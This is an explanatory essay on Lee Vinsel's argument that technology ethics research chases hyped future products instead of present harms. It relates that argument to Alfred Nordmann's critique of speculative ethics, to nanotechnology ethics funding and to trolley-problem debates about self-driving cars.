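# Lee Vinsel on technology ethics research that follows speculative futures

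## Lee Vinsel's argument about technology ethics

Lee Vinsel is a historian of technology at Virginia Tech. He argues that much research on the ethics of technology follows products that companies have announced and investors are excited about, and neglects the damage that ordinary technologies do to people now. He has made this argument in essays since 2021, directed mostly at colleagues in his own field, science and technology studies (STS), which studies how science, technology and society shape one another.

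Vinsel trained as a historian at Carnegie Mellon University, and his early work was on energy policy and regulation. His first book, *Moving Violations*, which Virginia Tech's profile of him dates to 2019, covers the experts and regulations that shaped the automobile in the United States. In 2015 he co-founded The Maintainers, a research network that studies repair, upkeep and other mundane work with technology. According to Carnegie Mellon, it began as a critique of hollow talk about innovation. He and the historian Andrew Russell continued that critique in *The Innovation Delusion* (2020). Vinsel now hosts *Peoples & Things*, a podcast about human life with technology.

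His complaint about technology ethics continues this work. In a 2017 talk, *In the Name of Innovation*, Vinsel said that talk of innovation survives because it serves so many interests, including tech executives seeking investors and university presidents seeking federal research money, and that it leads people to ignore maintenance. In 2021 he accused many critics of technology of making a living from the same talk.

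An emerging technology is one that somebody has announced or is developing but that few people use yet. Hype means claims about a technology's future effects that go beyond the evidence and attract money or attention. Vinsel coined "criti-hype" in his 2021 essay "You're Doing It Wrong" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. This account of the essay relies on works that discuss it, not on its text. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji et al., 2022) summarises the essay's claim that critics often hype the technologies they criticise and so inflate the sense of danger. Suppose a company claims that its software reads emotions from faces. A critic who warns that employers will soon know what every worker feels has accepted the company's claim and objects only to the consequences. The critic could avoid this by asking whether the software can read emotions at all.

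### Five premises and a conclusion

Vinsel developed the argument over several pieces of writing. The one most concerned with how scholars choose their subjects is an essay of April 2024, "Start Where the Pain Is". Neil Selwyn, a professor of education at Monash University in Australia, gave a detailed account of it in a commentary that the National Education Policy Center republished. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

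1. Forecasts about new technologies are often wrong.
2. Critics often accept the forecasts anyway and change only the verdict, from good to bad.
3. Grants, citations and book contracts reward them for doing so.
4. Research time is scarce, and a year spent on one subject is a year lost to another.
5. Present harm, the damage that technologies in use are doing to people now, therefore goes unstudied.

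The conclusion is that researchers should choose their topics by starting from suffering, and only then ask what part technology plays in it.

Support for the claim about forecasts comes from Vinsel's writing for business and policy readers. In *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI* (2023), he wrote that early stories about new technologies are "almost always wrong". *Web3, the Metaverse, and the Lack of Useful Innovation* (Funk, Vinsel and McConnell, 2022) reviews recent technologies that failed to meet expectations. For AI, it compares predicted economic gains of $15 trillion by 2030 with a market of only $51.5 billion in 2021. The comparison is poor because gains across a whole economy are a different quantity from sales, and in 2021 the forecast still had nine years to run. But the argument depends only on forecasts failing often enough that a scholar should check one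 before building a research programme on it.

Raji and colleagues found in the 2021 essay the claim that critics adopt the forecasts. Selwyn reports the same claim from the 2024 essay, where a product launch surrounded by industry hype is enough to make even a jaded critic write counterarguments. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann had already made a similar objection to speculative ethics, meaning ethical debate that assumes a technology will arrive without showing that it is likely to.

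The evidence on rewards again comes from Selwyn, who writes that work on hyped technologies quickly attracts citations, book contracts and money from funders who want to break new ground. This is plausible, but Selwyn gives no figures, and without them we can't tell whether a study of a hyped technology does better than an equally good study of an old one.

Selwyn reports no separate argument that research time is scarce, but the premise is implicit in his talk of researchers "being distracted" by hyped technologies. Economists call this kind of loss an opportunity cost, meaning what people give up when they spend time or money on one thing instead of another. The premise is hard to deny for a single scholar but less simple for a whole field, because a funder who set money aside for the ethics of self-driving cars might never have spent it on a study of bus services, and an ethicist who is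 good at the first kind of work may be no good at the second. The opportunity cost of speculative work therefore depends on how much of the money and talent could have gone to other research.

The claim that present harm goes unstudied is too broad. Selwyn says that critical scholars overlook the familiar technologies that cause widespread suffering, but he also says that there is a rich research literature on hardship, discrimination and exhaustion in education. If Selwyn is right, the researchers who study these problems leave out the part that everyday technology plays in them. That gap is smaller than the claim suggests, but STS scholars still ought to be the ones to fill it.

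### The 2024 essay and its model study

"Start Where the Pain Is" criticizes progressive academics who publicly decry injustice and then research something else. In Selwyn's account, these scholars condemn the harm that technology does but choose to study inventions that Vinsel at one point calls "barely existing". Selwyn's examples are facial recognition and self-driving cars, though facial recognition is an odd choice, since by 2024 police forces were using it and millions of people unlocked their phones with it. Vinsel is accusing these academics of inconsistency, so the criticism doesn't apply to a scholar who studies future technologies out of curiosity and has never claimed to be doing it for the poor. Selwyn paraphrases Vinsel's closing thought as similarly conditional, saying that people who claim to care most about human suffering have to study actual human suffering.

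Vinsel proposes that researchers instead start with the established literatures on inequality, injustice and disadvantage, find out who is suffering and from what, and then trace back to the technologies involved, treating them as one material cause among many. Selwyn quotes Vinsel's list of the things people lack, which includes safe housing, clean water and air, healthy food, energy, medicine, waste management, accessible transport, leisure and "headspace". The list ends with the many sources of stress that ruin people's physical and mental health. Most of the things people lack depend on old technologies such as pipes, sewers, power lines and buses, so a scholar who started from this list would seldom write about new products.

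Vinsel points to the sociologist Julia Ticona's book *Left to Our Own Devices* (2022) as a model. It studies how people in insecure jobs use their phones and laptops to get by. Ticona recruited people she met in phone shops, petrol stations and convenience stores, Selwyn reports, rather than starting from the ride-hailing and delivery apps that were attracting attention at the time. The project began as a doctoral dissertation (2016) with 86 interviews in three American cities. The book draws on 100 interviews in four American cities, with workers ranging from low-paid landscapers and shop workers to high-paid freelance consultants.

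Ticona found a great deal of unpaid work. In an interview with Ilana Gershon for the CaMP Anthropology blog (2022), she described the "digital hustle", her name for the work that insecure workers do on their own devices to coordinate schedules, keep clients, find new income and stay connected. Everybody hustled, but on very different terms. When she asked interviewees about their phone bills, nearly all the well-paid ones could give only a rough figure, while most of the low-paid ones knew the exact amount and what rival companies charged. One highly paid government contractor searched openly for new jobs at her desk, because networking was part of her current project and nobody would have thought it strange. An electronics shop encouraged a worker to look up prices on her own phone because its computers were so old, but her manager gave her a stern warning after seeing her use the phone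 to fill in required paperwork. Ticona uses the term "digital privilege" for this difference, in which some workers win approval for the same skill that gets others reprimanded.

Ticona's finding about phone leases best shows the kind of research Vinsel wants. Researchers on the "digital divide" have usually worried about people without internet access, but Ticona's low-paid interviewees had access and paid too much for it. Leasing schemes spread the payments for a phone over many months and charged more in total than it would have cost to buy outright. Ticona calls this "predatory inclusion", a term from Louise Seamster and Raphaël Charron-Chénier for companies letting in people they had long shut out, but on terms that cancel the benefit. Researchers can see this harm without a forecast, and one who was watching for the next big app would probably have missed it.

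Still, the study fits Vinsel's rule less exactly than his praise suggests. Ticona's dissertation set out to examine how people use their personal devices, so it started with a technology, though a common one. She also needed the well-paid interviewees, who were suffering least, because the idea of digital privilege comes from comparing the two groups. She acknowledges that she could learn from interviews how people make sense of their working lives, but could not watch events as they unfolded. In practice, she studied an ordinary technology in the lives of people under strain, and this seems a better rule than the literal instruction to begin with pain and wait for a technology to appear.

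In a 2025 essay, which the newsletter *Petit Fours* (2025) quotes, Vinsel added a requirement about method. He accepts criticism of social media's bad effects but says it is convincing only if it "starts from a realistic picture of the way the world is", which requires working to understand the people who use the technology. His current book project, a history of bad jobs, follows the 2024 rule more closely than Ticona's study does. According to Virginia Tech's list of faculty experts, its question is why so many American households can barely make ends meet.

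### The argument applied to schools

Selwyn applies the argument to his own field, educational technology. He admits that he has been tempted to join the attack on emotion-detection software and on EEG headbands, which record electrical activity in the brain, without checking how many schools use them. He says hardly any do. He makes a similar point about online proctoring, software that monitors students while they sit exams remotely, which set off a wave of opinion pieces and articles during the pandemic. Selwyn agrees that the software was egregious in the few universities that used it and that people there had to push back, but he considers it a niche product that most universities never adopted. His case rests on how rare these products are, yet he gives no adoption figures for any of them.

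He contrasts them with the "crappy software and rotting platforms" that students and teachers have to use every day. Bad software does harm in combination with other problems, such as a student's lack of money, an institution that monitors and discriminates, or a teacher close to burnout. Selwyn wants studies of the workarounds students invent for their universities' platforms, and of the role of digital tools in teachers' growing workloads. He also wants to know how students use technology to organise protests and how universities use it to suppress them.

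The interest in protest shows that the rule does not keep researchers away from surveillance, and it would not have kept them away from proctoring either. Somebody who spent the spring of 2020 asking students at one of the affected universities what was making their lives miserable could well have heard about the exam software, along with rent, lost jobs and bad internet connections. The difference is that the study would have covered proctoring in proportion to how much it affected students' lives.

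### Harms that have not happened yet

Selwyn acknowledges that there may be value in watching for new threats, working out where educational technology is heading, and acting before a harm becomes widespread. But he thinks critics overestimate their influence, since their "scathing takedowns" are not the real reason these products fail to spread. He argues that many of the companies never meant to build and sell them at scale. They were developing an idea to attract investment, and critics help them do that when they treat the idea as a serious threat.

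One of Selwyn's own examples is evidence against this. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, follows the fight over emotion-recognition software in the European Union's AI Act. The first draft only required that people be told about such systems and given some extra data protection. A large coalition of civil society groups objected that the software could not work because it assumed that facial expressions match inner feelings in the same way in everyone, a theory scientists had repeatedly refuted. The final Act prohibited emotion detection at work and in education, but exempted the detection and investigation of crime. Sharma credits the campaigners with influencing the result, although political compromise cut back much of what they had asked for.

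So critics did help to get a technology banned from European classrooms when, if Selwyn is right about adoption, hardly any school was using it. It is unclear whether the ban prevented any harm, because schools might never have bought the software anyway. The United States is a rough comparison, since Sharma found no major federal policy on emotion recognition there. If American schools have not bought the software even without a ban, Selwyn's explanation looks better, but if they have started buying it, the European campaign was worth the effort.

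The campaign also shows that two complaints Vinsel tends to make together can apply separately. The groups broke his rule about topics by choosing a technology that was emerging, at least in schools. But they did not commit criti-hype, because they denied that the product could do what its makers claimed. Sharma warns advocates against criti-hype and advises them to ask first whether a system works at all, which a scholar can do while still studying new products.

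Whether a technology barely exists also depends on where one looks. Emotion detection may be almost absent from the schools Selwyn has in mind, but Sharma reports that the Chinese government monitors people's emotional states in schools and other settings. In 2018, the EU began using a system at its border that purported to detect lying from travellers' facial movements. The advice to "start where the pain is" doesn't specify whose pain, and researchers who ask only people nearby will mistake some present harms for speculative ones.

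Selwyn's answer does not resolve a harder problem, which is that some harms can be prevented only before anyone feels them. If a material causes disease twenty years after exposure, there will be no patients to interview in the fifth year, when a ban would do the most good. Laws and long contracts raise a similar problem. The time to argue about emotion detection in European schools was while legislators were drafting the Act, and a researcher who waited for pupils to complain would have missed the vote. Researchers who followed Vinsel's rule literally would study such cases too late.

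A defender of the rule could partly answer this objection by pointing out that many new products threaten to worsen an old harm, and that the people who know the old harm are the best placed to see it coming. Someone who has spent years studying how managers monitor call-centre staff can anticipate what emotion-detection software would do there without a futurist's help. Research that starts from suffering can therefore give early warning of some harms, but not of those without precedent or those whose victims do not yet know they have been exposed. To study these, some researchers will have to work from forecasts, which may be wrong. Selwyn's wording leaves them some room, because he objects to "sustained" attention to speculative products. He wanted people to fight proctoring software wherever a university had introduced it.

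## Ethics that starts from an imagined future, and who funds it

Philosophers objected to speculative ethics well before Vinsel wrote his essays. In the early 2000s, governments were spending heavily on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Its promoters predicted mind-reading machines, abundant goods and the end of ageing, and ethicists debated whether these developments would be good for us. Nordmann (2007) objected in *If and Then* that they were debating technologies nobody had good reason to expect.

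Vinsel criticizes talk of removing the limits of the human body and mind, for instance by extending life indefinitely or joining brains to computers. His criticism does not cover glasses, cosmetic surgery and Viagra, which already exist and help people without removing those limits.

### From "if" to "then"

An if-and-then statement starts with a technology that might exist one day and ends with a consequence that seems to need attention now. By the end, the speaker is treating the possible technology as a fact. One such statement is that if engineers could connect brains directly to machines, the machines might read our thoughts, so we need to protect mental privacy. Another is that if machines become more independent, we need to change the criminal law to hold them responsible.

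Nordmann's clearest example is immortality. He accepts that if we could ever stop ageing and become immortal, we would have to ask whether withholding immortality was a kind of murder. Nobody has to act on this today, because nobody can stop ageing. He then gives the shortened version, in which anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality within a relevant period is complicit in murder. The condition has changed from whether the technology exists to whether somebody doubts it, and an open question about murder has become an accusation. People now seem to have a duty to support the research, however unlikely it is to succeed, and they can't ask how likely that is without appearing callous.

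Nordmann wrote the shortened sentence himself. The closest statement he quotes from an advocate is Aubrey de Grey's remark that he sees no difference between saving lives through medicine and saving them by defeating ageing. Someone could believe this without thinking sceptics are accomplices to murder. The example shows how the argument works, but it isn't evidence that people often make it so crudely.

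Nordmann is equally critical of opponents of enhancement who write long arguments against it, since they too have accepted that it is coming. Fourteen years later, Vinsel made much the same complaint about critics of technology when he coined "criti-hype".

### Nordmann's three objections

Nordmann calls the reasoning a sleight of hand, because the speaker moves on to the consequences without giving evidence for the "if". He cites a *Guardian* article predicting that people would routinely use brain implants within 30 years. The article said this was not far-fetched, but its support was that scientists were thinking about such scenarios and people were debating them fiercely. Promoters also tend to confuse what the laws of nature allow with what engineers can build.

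Another of Nordmann's examples is a forecast in the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer links. Completely paralysed patients with implanted electrodes could spell out words on a computer at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and at 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, in 2006. At a similar rate of progress, according to the minutes, patients might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replies that spelling by concentrating hard is different from transmitting thoughts, so there was no trend to extend. He is right about mind-reading, but the forecast he quotes was only about speed, which did show a trend, though a very short one.

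Nordmann is less fair to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level artificial intelligence rests on a big assumption. Nordmann accuses him of treating the two possibilities as equally likely just because nobody can rule either out. But Bostrom concluded that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI, which doesn't require believing it is as likely as not. Nordmann's example is also less convincing now, given what AI can do.

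Nordmann's objection about scarcity is closest to Vinsel's view. He argues that ethical concern is limited, so people who devote it to incredible futures have less left for what is already happening. While ethicists worried about machines that might read thoughts from the brain, doctors were already using deep-brain stimulation, which sends signals into it. The treatment relieves tremors and severe depression, but it can also change a patient's mood, which Nordmann found disturbing enough to deserve the ethicists' attention. He also mentions radio tags and "smart" environments, which were spreading without any breakthrough in neuroscience.

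The third objection is that the questions are unintelligible. People change along with their technologies, so those who live with memory implants will have values that we don't share. If we judge the implants for them by our own values, we are being paternalistic. If we appeal to a fixed human nature, we assume something that history makes implausible, and if we decline to judge, we give up on ethics. Nordmann adds that nobody can say what a better human being would be as a whole. He asks whether humanity would be better off with a crowd of Gandhis. Because people can't answer, they discuss single traits such as strength or speed, as if they were improving a product.

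Nordmann's objection is too broad. Parents make decisions for children whose adult values they can't know, and we don't call those decisions unintelligible. Poisoning and imprisonment would also be bad for people with almost any values. Nordmann has a point against grand talk of transcending humanity, but the objection is a weak reply to someone who asks whether a planned implant will be safe.

### When the "if" has evidence behind it

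The example of climate change shows that Nordmann isn't against thinking ahead. "If current warming trends continue, the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades" has the same grammar as the sentence about immortality. But people responded by asking whether the trend was real, whether it would continue and what could stop it, rather than by working out an ethics for life under water. They could investigate all three questions in the present. The forecast also didn't depend on a scientific breakthrough.

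Nordmann later turned this contrast into a general distinction in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*. Firefighters can train for a plane crashing into a nuclear power plant because versions of such accidents have happened before. Rising seas likewise belong to the world as we know it. A society in which machines read minds would be a different world, and he thinks we cannot know enough about it to prepare. He adds that people who look too hard for the future miss the present, as when policymakers who expected the latest science to determine the future of energy were surprised by fracking, an old idea.

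The distinction is too strict if it requires a precedent. Physicists who warned of a uranium bomb in 1939 had never seen one, but they could reason from measurements of nuclear fission. Like climate scientists, they had evidence for the "if", and requiring such evidence seems a better test than requiring a precedent.

### A market for nanotechnology ethics

In *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), Nordmann and Arie Rip, who studies science and technology policy at the University of Twente, turned to the conditions that encouraged this reasoning. In 2003, three researchers at the University of Toronto had warned that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind the science. By 2009, nanotechnology ethics had its own journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. Nordmann and Rip thought most of this work was too futuristic. They wrote that there was now a market for nanotechnology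 ethics, and that ethicists had responded by supplying too much speculation.

Nordmann and Rip also explain why a technology's promoters would welcome ethical debate about its imagined future. When a philosopher discusses the technology's dangers, it seems more powerful and its promises more credible, so the most visionary promoters are the first to call for such debate. Meanwhile, hardly anyone has an incentive to check the promises. In medicine, ethicists worried that nanotechnology would diagnose diseases doctors could not treat. Nordmann and Rip reply that more data about a patient do not improve diagnosis until somebody shows which measurements are causally linked to disease. Remote monitoring was likely to change how patients dealt with doctors and hospitals, but it had received little attention.

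They recommend that ethicists examine the quality of promises and study particular nanotechnologies, since antibacterial surfaces and smaller computer chips raise different questions. But their commentary is only two pages long, and they count publications without counting how many were speculative, so "over-supply" is their own judgement, though both knew the field well.

### What the funders asked for

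Public money for this kind of ethics began with the Human Genome Project, the effort to read the whole of human DNA. In 1990 its two American funders set up programmes on its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) committed 5% of its project budget and the Department of Energy 3%. Together they had spent more than $76 million by the end of the 1999 fiscal year, according to NHGRI's *ERPEG Final Report* (2000). In 1993 Congress ordered that at least 5% of the project's budget at the National Institutes of Health go to ELSI research, according to an account from NHGRI (2014), which also quotes the programme's director as saying that it began "almost as an afterthought". The programme has outlived the project, and its share came to $23.53 million in fiscal 2023, according to NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications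 (ELSI) Research Program* (2024).

Nanotechnology had no such programme at first. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, invited proposals on nanotechnology's social implications in fiscal 2001, but it received few and funded none. A National Academy of Sciences review gave three reasons. Social scientists had to compete with physicists and engineers for the same money, the study of social implications was one of six optional extras, and the committees that reviewed the proposals had no social scientists on them. The background paper for an April 2003 hearing, in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), quotes this explanation.

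Langdon Winner, a political theorist of technology, testified at the hearing. In abridged testimony published by the online newsletter NetFuture (2003), he supported research on the social side of nanotechnology but advised Congress not to pass a "Nanoethicist Full Employment Act". He expected scholars who made careers of such work to become too close to the scientists and choose comfortable questions. He said bioethicists rarely say "no". He also complained that nanotechnologists were developing tools and then looking for uses, when they should have started from society's basic needs. This comes close to the rule Vinsel proposed in 2024.

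The bill became law that December. U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) required the government to set up a research programme on ethical, legal, environmental and other social concerns, and required the new nanotechnology research centres to work on them too. The act authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years, without reserving a percentage for ethics. The concerns had to include the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". Congress also ordered a study of the need for standards on several subjects, including self-replicating machines and their release into the environment. In an analysis of the act, Fisher and Mahajan describe "dueling technology policies", because Congress wanted rapid development and also wanted researchers to attend to public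 concerns along the way.

### Whether money chose the topics

Funding clearly helped determine which field scholars studied. When the NSF only invited social scientists to apply, few did, but six years after the act, the large literature that Nordmann and Rip describe had appeared. This fits the idea that funding drew scholars in, although nanotechnology was also becoming better known over those years, and some scholars would probably have studied it anyway.

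It is less clear that money made the work speculative. The futuristic topics were older than the act. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned in 2000 that self-replicating robots might endanger humanity, and Michael Crichton put a swarm of them in a novel in 2002. The hearing's background paper mentions both. Congress gave scholars an official reason to study ideas that were already popular. But the act also covered environmental concerns and required the programme to hold public discussions, so a researcher could have satisfied it without writing about superhuman intelligence.

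The genome programmes are stronger evidence that money alone doesn't explain the speculation. The eight reviewers who wrote the 2000 report found many practical studies on matters such as clinical care, and too few studies by philosophers, economists and anthropologists. One group of projects had produced guidance on testing people for inherited cancer risks and on their follow-up care. The reviewers advised the programmes to keep out of human cloning and stem cells for now, but wanted more attention to genetic enhancement. If reserving a fixed share of funding for ethics always produced speculation, these programmes should have produced a lot of it. That they didn't may be partly because genetic tests already existed and were being used with patients.

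*STS and the Spectre of ELSI* (2012), a post on the history of science blog American Science, argued that funding can also steer STS scholars away from old technologies without making them speculate. Its example was the American electricity system, which it said affected everyone but excited almost nobody in the field. The author also suspected that researchers who need scientists' cooperation for interviews and visits will soften their criticism. The evidence was mostly personal impression, along with a scan of one conference programme in which industrial technologies hardly appeared. Readers' comments address the author as Lee, but the post gives no surname, so this isn't enough to credit it to Vinsel.

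A list of the grants made under the 2003 act, sorted by whether the technology existed, would do much to settle the matter. The evidence so far suggests that public funding led many scholars to study nanotechnology and made its more fantastic futures respectable, but did not force anyone to reason badly about them.

### Unlikely but severe harms

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that ethicists should put their effort where it will protect or produce the most value, rather than asking whether an issue is speculative. She argued that a terrible enough outcome can be worth preparing for even when it is very unlikely.

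Suppose a future technology has a 1% chance of harming a million people, while a technology already in use is certain to harm 5,000. Expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by the number of people harmed. For the future technology that is 10,000 people, so on Roache's reasoning it deserves more attention. The same is true for any chance above 0.5%. At 0.1%, the expected harm is only 1,000 people, so the existing technology deserves more attention.

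Roache is therefore right that a low probability does not settle the matter. But her method requires someone to tell a 1% probability from a 0.1% one, and nobody could do that for thought-reading machines in 2008. Nordmann later argued that we can judge likelihoods only for the kinds of consequence we already know. That doesn't help him much, because not knowing a probability is no reason to treat it as zero.

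The comparison also leaves out how much harm the research would prevent. If a year's work could spare half of the 5,000 people but would cut the expected 10,000 by only a tenth, it would prevent 2,500 harms now or 1,000 later, so the present harm would come first even at 1%. Nordmann and Rip make the general point that supporters of early reflection overlook its opportunity costs. Sometimes work on the future harm will prevent more, since a danger can be much easier to prevent before anyone has built the product.

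### Speculation for other purposes

Armin Grunwald, who works on technology assessment, offered a different defence in 2010. He accepted much of the criticism but thought ethicists had misnamed their work. *Explorative Nanophilosophy* argues that reflection on speculative technologies can never count as applied ethics, which is supposed to guide decisions. It belongs to exploratory philosophy, which examines what our visions of the future mean, how much anyone knows about them and what they assume about human beings.

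Nordmann can accept nearly all of this. He doesn't object to thought experiments, because philosophers who imagine an evil demon or a brain in a vat do not expect to meet one, and in his later paper he recommends Grunwald's way of interpreting visions of the future. *Speculating about technology in ethics*, a post from the Oxford Martin School, makes a similar distinction. It discusses an imaginary drug that improves surgeons' performance, from which we can learn about professional duties but not what the Royal College of Surgeons should put in its guidance today. Grunwald's proposal would make the field more honest about its results, but researchers would still have spent their time on speculation, and a funder who wanted advice on nanotechnology would still have paid for a different kind of philosophy.

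Casey Fiesler, who studies technology ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, defends speculation as a practical skill for designers. CU Boulder's *Intervention! How Ethical Speculation Could Prevent Future Tech Trouble* describes her five-year project, for which she received $549,513 from the NSF. She uses the term "ethical debt" for what results when a company assumes it can deal with a product's harms after release, by which time they have already happened. She planned to look for patterns in past controversies and then imagine future harms, particularly to marginalised groups. After that, she would teach students to speculate together about their designs, and develop and test a toolkit for designers.

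Nordmann's criticism largely doesn't apply here. A designer who asks how strangers might abuse a messaging app knows the app is coming because they are building it, and past controversies show what tends to go wrong. Fiesler does use the science-fiction series *Black Mirror* in class, but as practice for thinking about what her students might soon build. The description covers her plans rather than her results, so readers can't tell from it whether designers who use the toolkit release less harmful products. It does show that public money can pay for speculation about technologies close to release.

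### Where Vinsel and Nordmann differ

Several people saw the resemblance between the two arguments and recommended Nordmann's paper in public replies to Vinsel on social media. Altmetric, which tracks online mentions of research, lists these replies. One person agreed with much of what Vinsel had posted and said the paper had made a big impression during the nanotechnology debates. Another praised one of his threads and said discussions of geoengineering had the same problem, but had "more time for anticipatory governance" than Vinsel did. These replies don't show that Vinsel took his argument from Nordmann.

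Anticipatory governance means considering a range of possible futures early, so that institutions can steer a technology while it is still developing. Its leading advocate, David Guston of Arizona State University, has warned that an "ethical ostrich" who looks only at the present may help today's injustices to continue. Funders still ask for this kind of foresight. The NSF, for example, asked which results of research could cause significant public harm in the foreseeable future. In his response, *NSF CHIPS and Science Act Request for Information Response*, Guston (2025) put AI first, while noting that many of the issues are common to most emerging technologies.

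Vinsel mainly argues that researchers choose hyped technologies because these bring them grants, citations and book contracts, while Nordmann mainly criticizes how they reason about the subjects they choose. A professor with no grant and no wish for fame can still treat a speculative "if" as established and reason from it to a "then", and an ambitious one can use grant money to find out whether the technology works. Better incentives would therefore address most of Vinsel's complaint but leave much of Nordmann's unresolved.

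Nordmann and Vinsel also disagree about what to study instead. The subjects Nordmann considered neglected, such as deep-brain stimulation and new materials, were fairly new, and he would accept research on an emerging technology as long as there was good evidence for the "if". Vinsel wants scholars to begin with people who lack decent housing or clean water, and he would not consider a sound forecast about a brain implant reason enough to study it.

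## Self-driving cars and the trolley problem

Selwyn counts self-driving cars among the hyped technologies that distract scholars from present harm. Ethicists who write about these cars have often used the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone must choose who dies when not everyone can be saved. Vinsel does not seem to have published anything on the trolley problem, so the criticisms of it come from other scholars. Several resemble his complaint, accusing ethicists of studying unusual crashes and ignoring ordinary traffic.

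### From trolleys to cars

In the best-known "trolley case", a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, reports that most philosophers would let the bystander divert the trolley, while most laypeople think it wrong to push the man. Each choice kills one person to save five, so the puzzle is why our judgements differ. Philosophers have worked on it since Philippa Foot's 1967 paper.

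The car version of the trolley problem usually involves a pedestrian and a wall. In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) describes a car approaching a tunnel when somebody suddenly appears in front of it. The car can run the person over, or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill its passenger. By 2015 the comparison was common enough that Ken Shotts, a political economist at Stanford's business school, used it in an interview with the school (Stanford GSB, 2015). It appeals partly because human drivers react to an emergency in an instant, whereas programmers have months to decide what a car should do.

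Surveys also found that most people thought a car should minimise deaths but were unwilling to ride in one that might sacrifice them to do it. If buyers avoid such cars, the public may miss out on whatever safety the technology could bring.

### The Moral Machine

The largest study of these choices was the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016. It showed visitors a driverless car whose brakes had failed and asked which of two groups it should kill. Each session had 13 scenarios, which varied the number of people and their age, sex, fitness and social status. The scenarios also varied whether the victims were humans or pets, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve.

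Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2018. They had collected nearly 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries. In countries with more economic inequality, visitors distinguished more between characters of high and low social status.

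The sample was huge but unrepresentative, because people chose to visit the site, and those who gave their details were mostly young, college-educated men. A real car also could not make some of the choices, because it cannot tell an executive from an unemployed person by sight. Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT’s moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, write that the project was supposed to start a public discussion that would resolve the conflict between what people approve of and what they will ride in, but they think it gets in the way. Even a perfect survey would only have measured people's preferences, and nobody would want engineers to build in a preference for the rich because it was popular.

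### Whether a car could face the choice

Himmelreich doubts that such crashes can happen as philosophers describe them. A trolley case requires both a collision that the car can't avoid and enough steering to control who it hits. If the car's systems have failed, it probably can't steer towards anyone in particular. If they are working and the car is moving slowly, it may be able to steer into the wall, but that would only injure the passenger, so the choice is no longer between two deaths. At a speed that would kill the passenger, the car probably has no room left to manoeuvre.

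This argument depends on faults tending to occur together, which Himmelreich assumes but does not show. A car that lost its brakes but kept its steering could still face the choice, so he presents the argument only as a worry. He also rejects the simpler objection that trolley cases are too rare to matter. Even rare crashes will happen over enough miles, and the software will do something when they do. But rarity still matters to a scholar deciding what to study, because the expected harm from a type of crash depends on how often it occurs.

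Himmelreich's political objection holds no matter how common these crashes are. People disagree deeply, and for good reasons, about who should die in a trolley case. Even a philosopher who found the right answer would have no authority to build it into everyone's car. Himmelreich therefore wants ethicists to ask how people who disagree should make rules for the roads they share.

Roff's criticism concerns how the cars decide. She expected them to use some form of partially observed Markov decision process, a mathematical method for choosing a series of actions with incomplete knowledge of the surroundings. For instance, a car's sensors can't detect what is behind a parked van, so the software estimates the probability that a child is there. It picks the action with the highest expected reward, counting future rewards but giving later ones less weight. Then it takes new readings, revises the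 probabilities and chooses again. If the car slows down near the van, it has made the important decision several seconds before a trolley case could begin.

The reward is a set of numbers with which engineers specify, for example, how bad a collision is compared with a delay. To train a car for trolley cases, they would have to run it through hundreds or thousands of them and specify who should die in each, which philosophers can't agree on. Roff concludes that ethicists should examine the goals engineers choose and the trade-offs between them. Part of the trolley question remains, because engineers who set one penalty for hitting a pedestrian and another for injuring a passenger have taken a position on whose safety counts for more, even if they have never considered a trolley case.

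### Left turns

Himmelreich (2020) would rather ethicists studied ordinary manoeuvres, such as turning left across oncoming traffic. In the United States, this is among the most dangerous things drivers regularly do. The risk of any one turn is negligible, but Himmelreich points out in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* that small risks add up when one company decides how a whole fleet will drive.

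Suppose each left turn has a one-in-ten-million chance of injuring someone. A driver who makes ten a day would cause an injury about once in 2,700 years on average, and has little reason to think about the risk. A fleet that makes two million a day would cause about 73 injuries a year on average.

The company could send its cars around the block instead. If the detour took an extra minute, passengers would lose ten million minutes, or about 19 years, for every injury avoided. The detour would also carry risk. If that risk were one in 20 million, the company would prevent only half as many injuries, and passengers would lose 38 years for each one prevented. Whether the detour is worthwhile depends on how people value safety against time, and Himmelreich doesn't think a company should decide this alone. He suggests regulation or public participation, and perhaps letting passengers choose some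 settings.

Ordinary driving raises questions of fairness as well. A car could learn when to stop at a crossing by copying human drivers, but studies have found that drivers treat pedestrians differently according to race and age. American courts base damages partly on the income a victim's dependants have lost. A company that wanted to limit its legal bills would therefore have an incentive to make its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods. Scholars who followed Vinsel's rule could have found both problems, because both problems begin with an existing injustice.

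### What the bargain leaves out

Nassim JafariNaimi, a scholar of design and technology, argues in *Smart Cars/Moral Algorithms* that supporters of self-driving cars offer a false trade-off. They say the cars will prevent many accidents, and that in return people must accept algorithms that sometimes decide who dies. JafariNaimi says that someone who cared about the people killed in car crashes would also ask why certain groups are more vulnerable, and would reconsider how people travel and how cities are designed.

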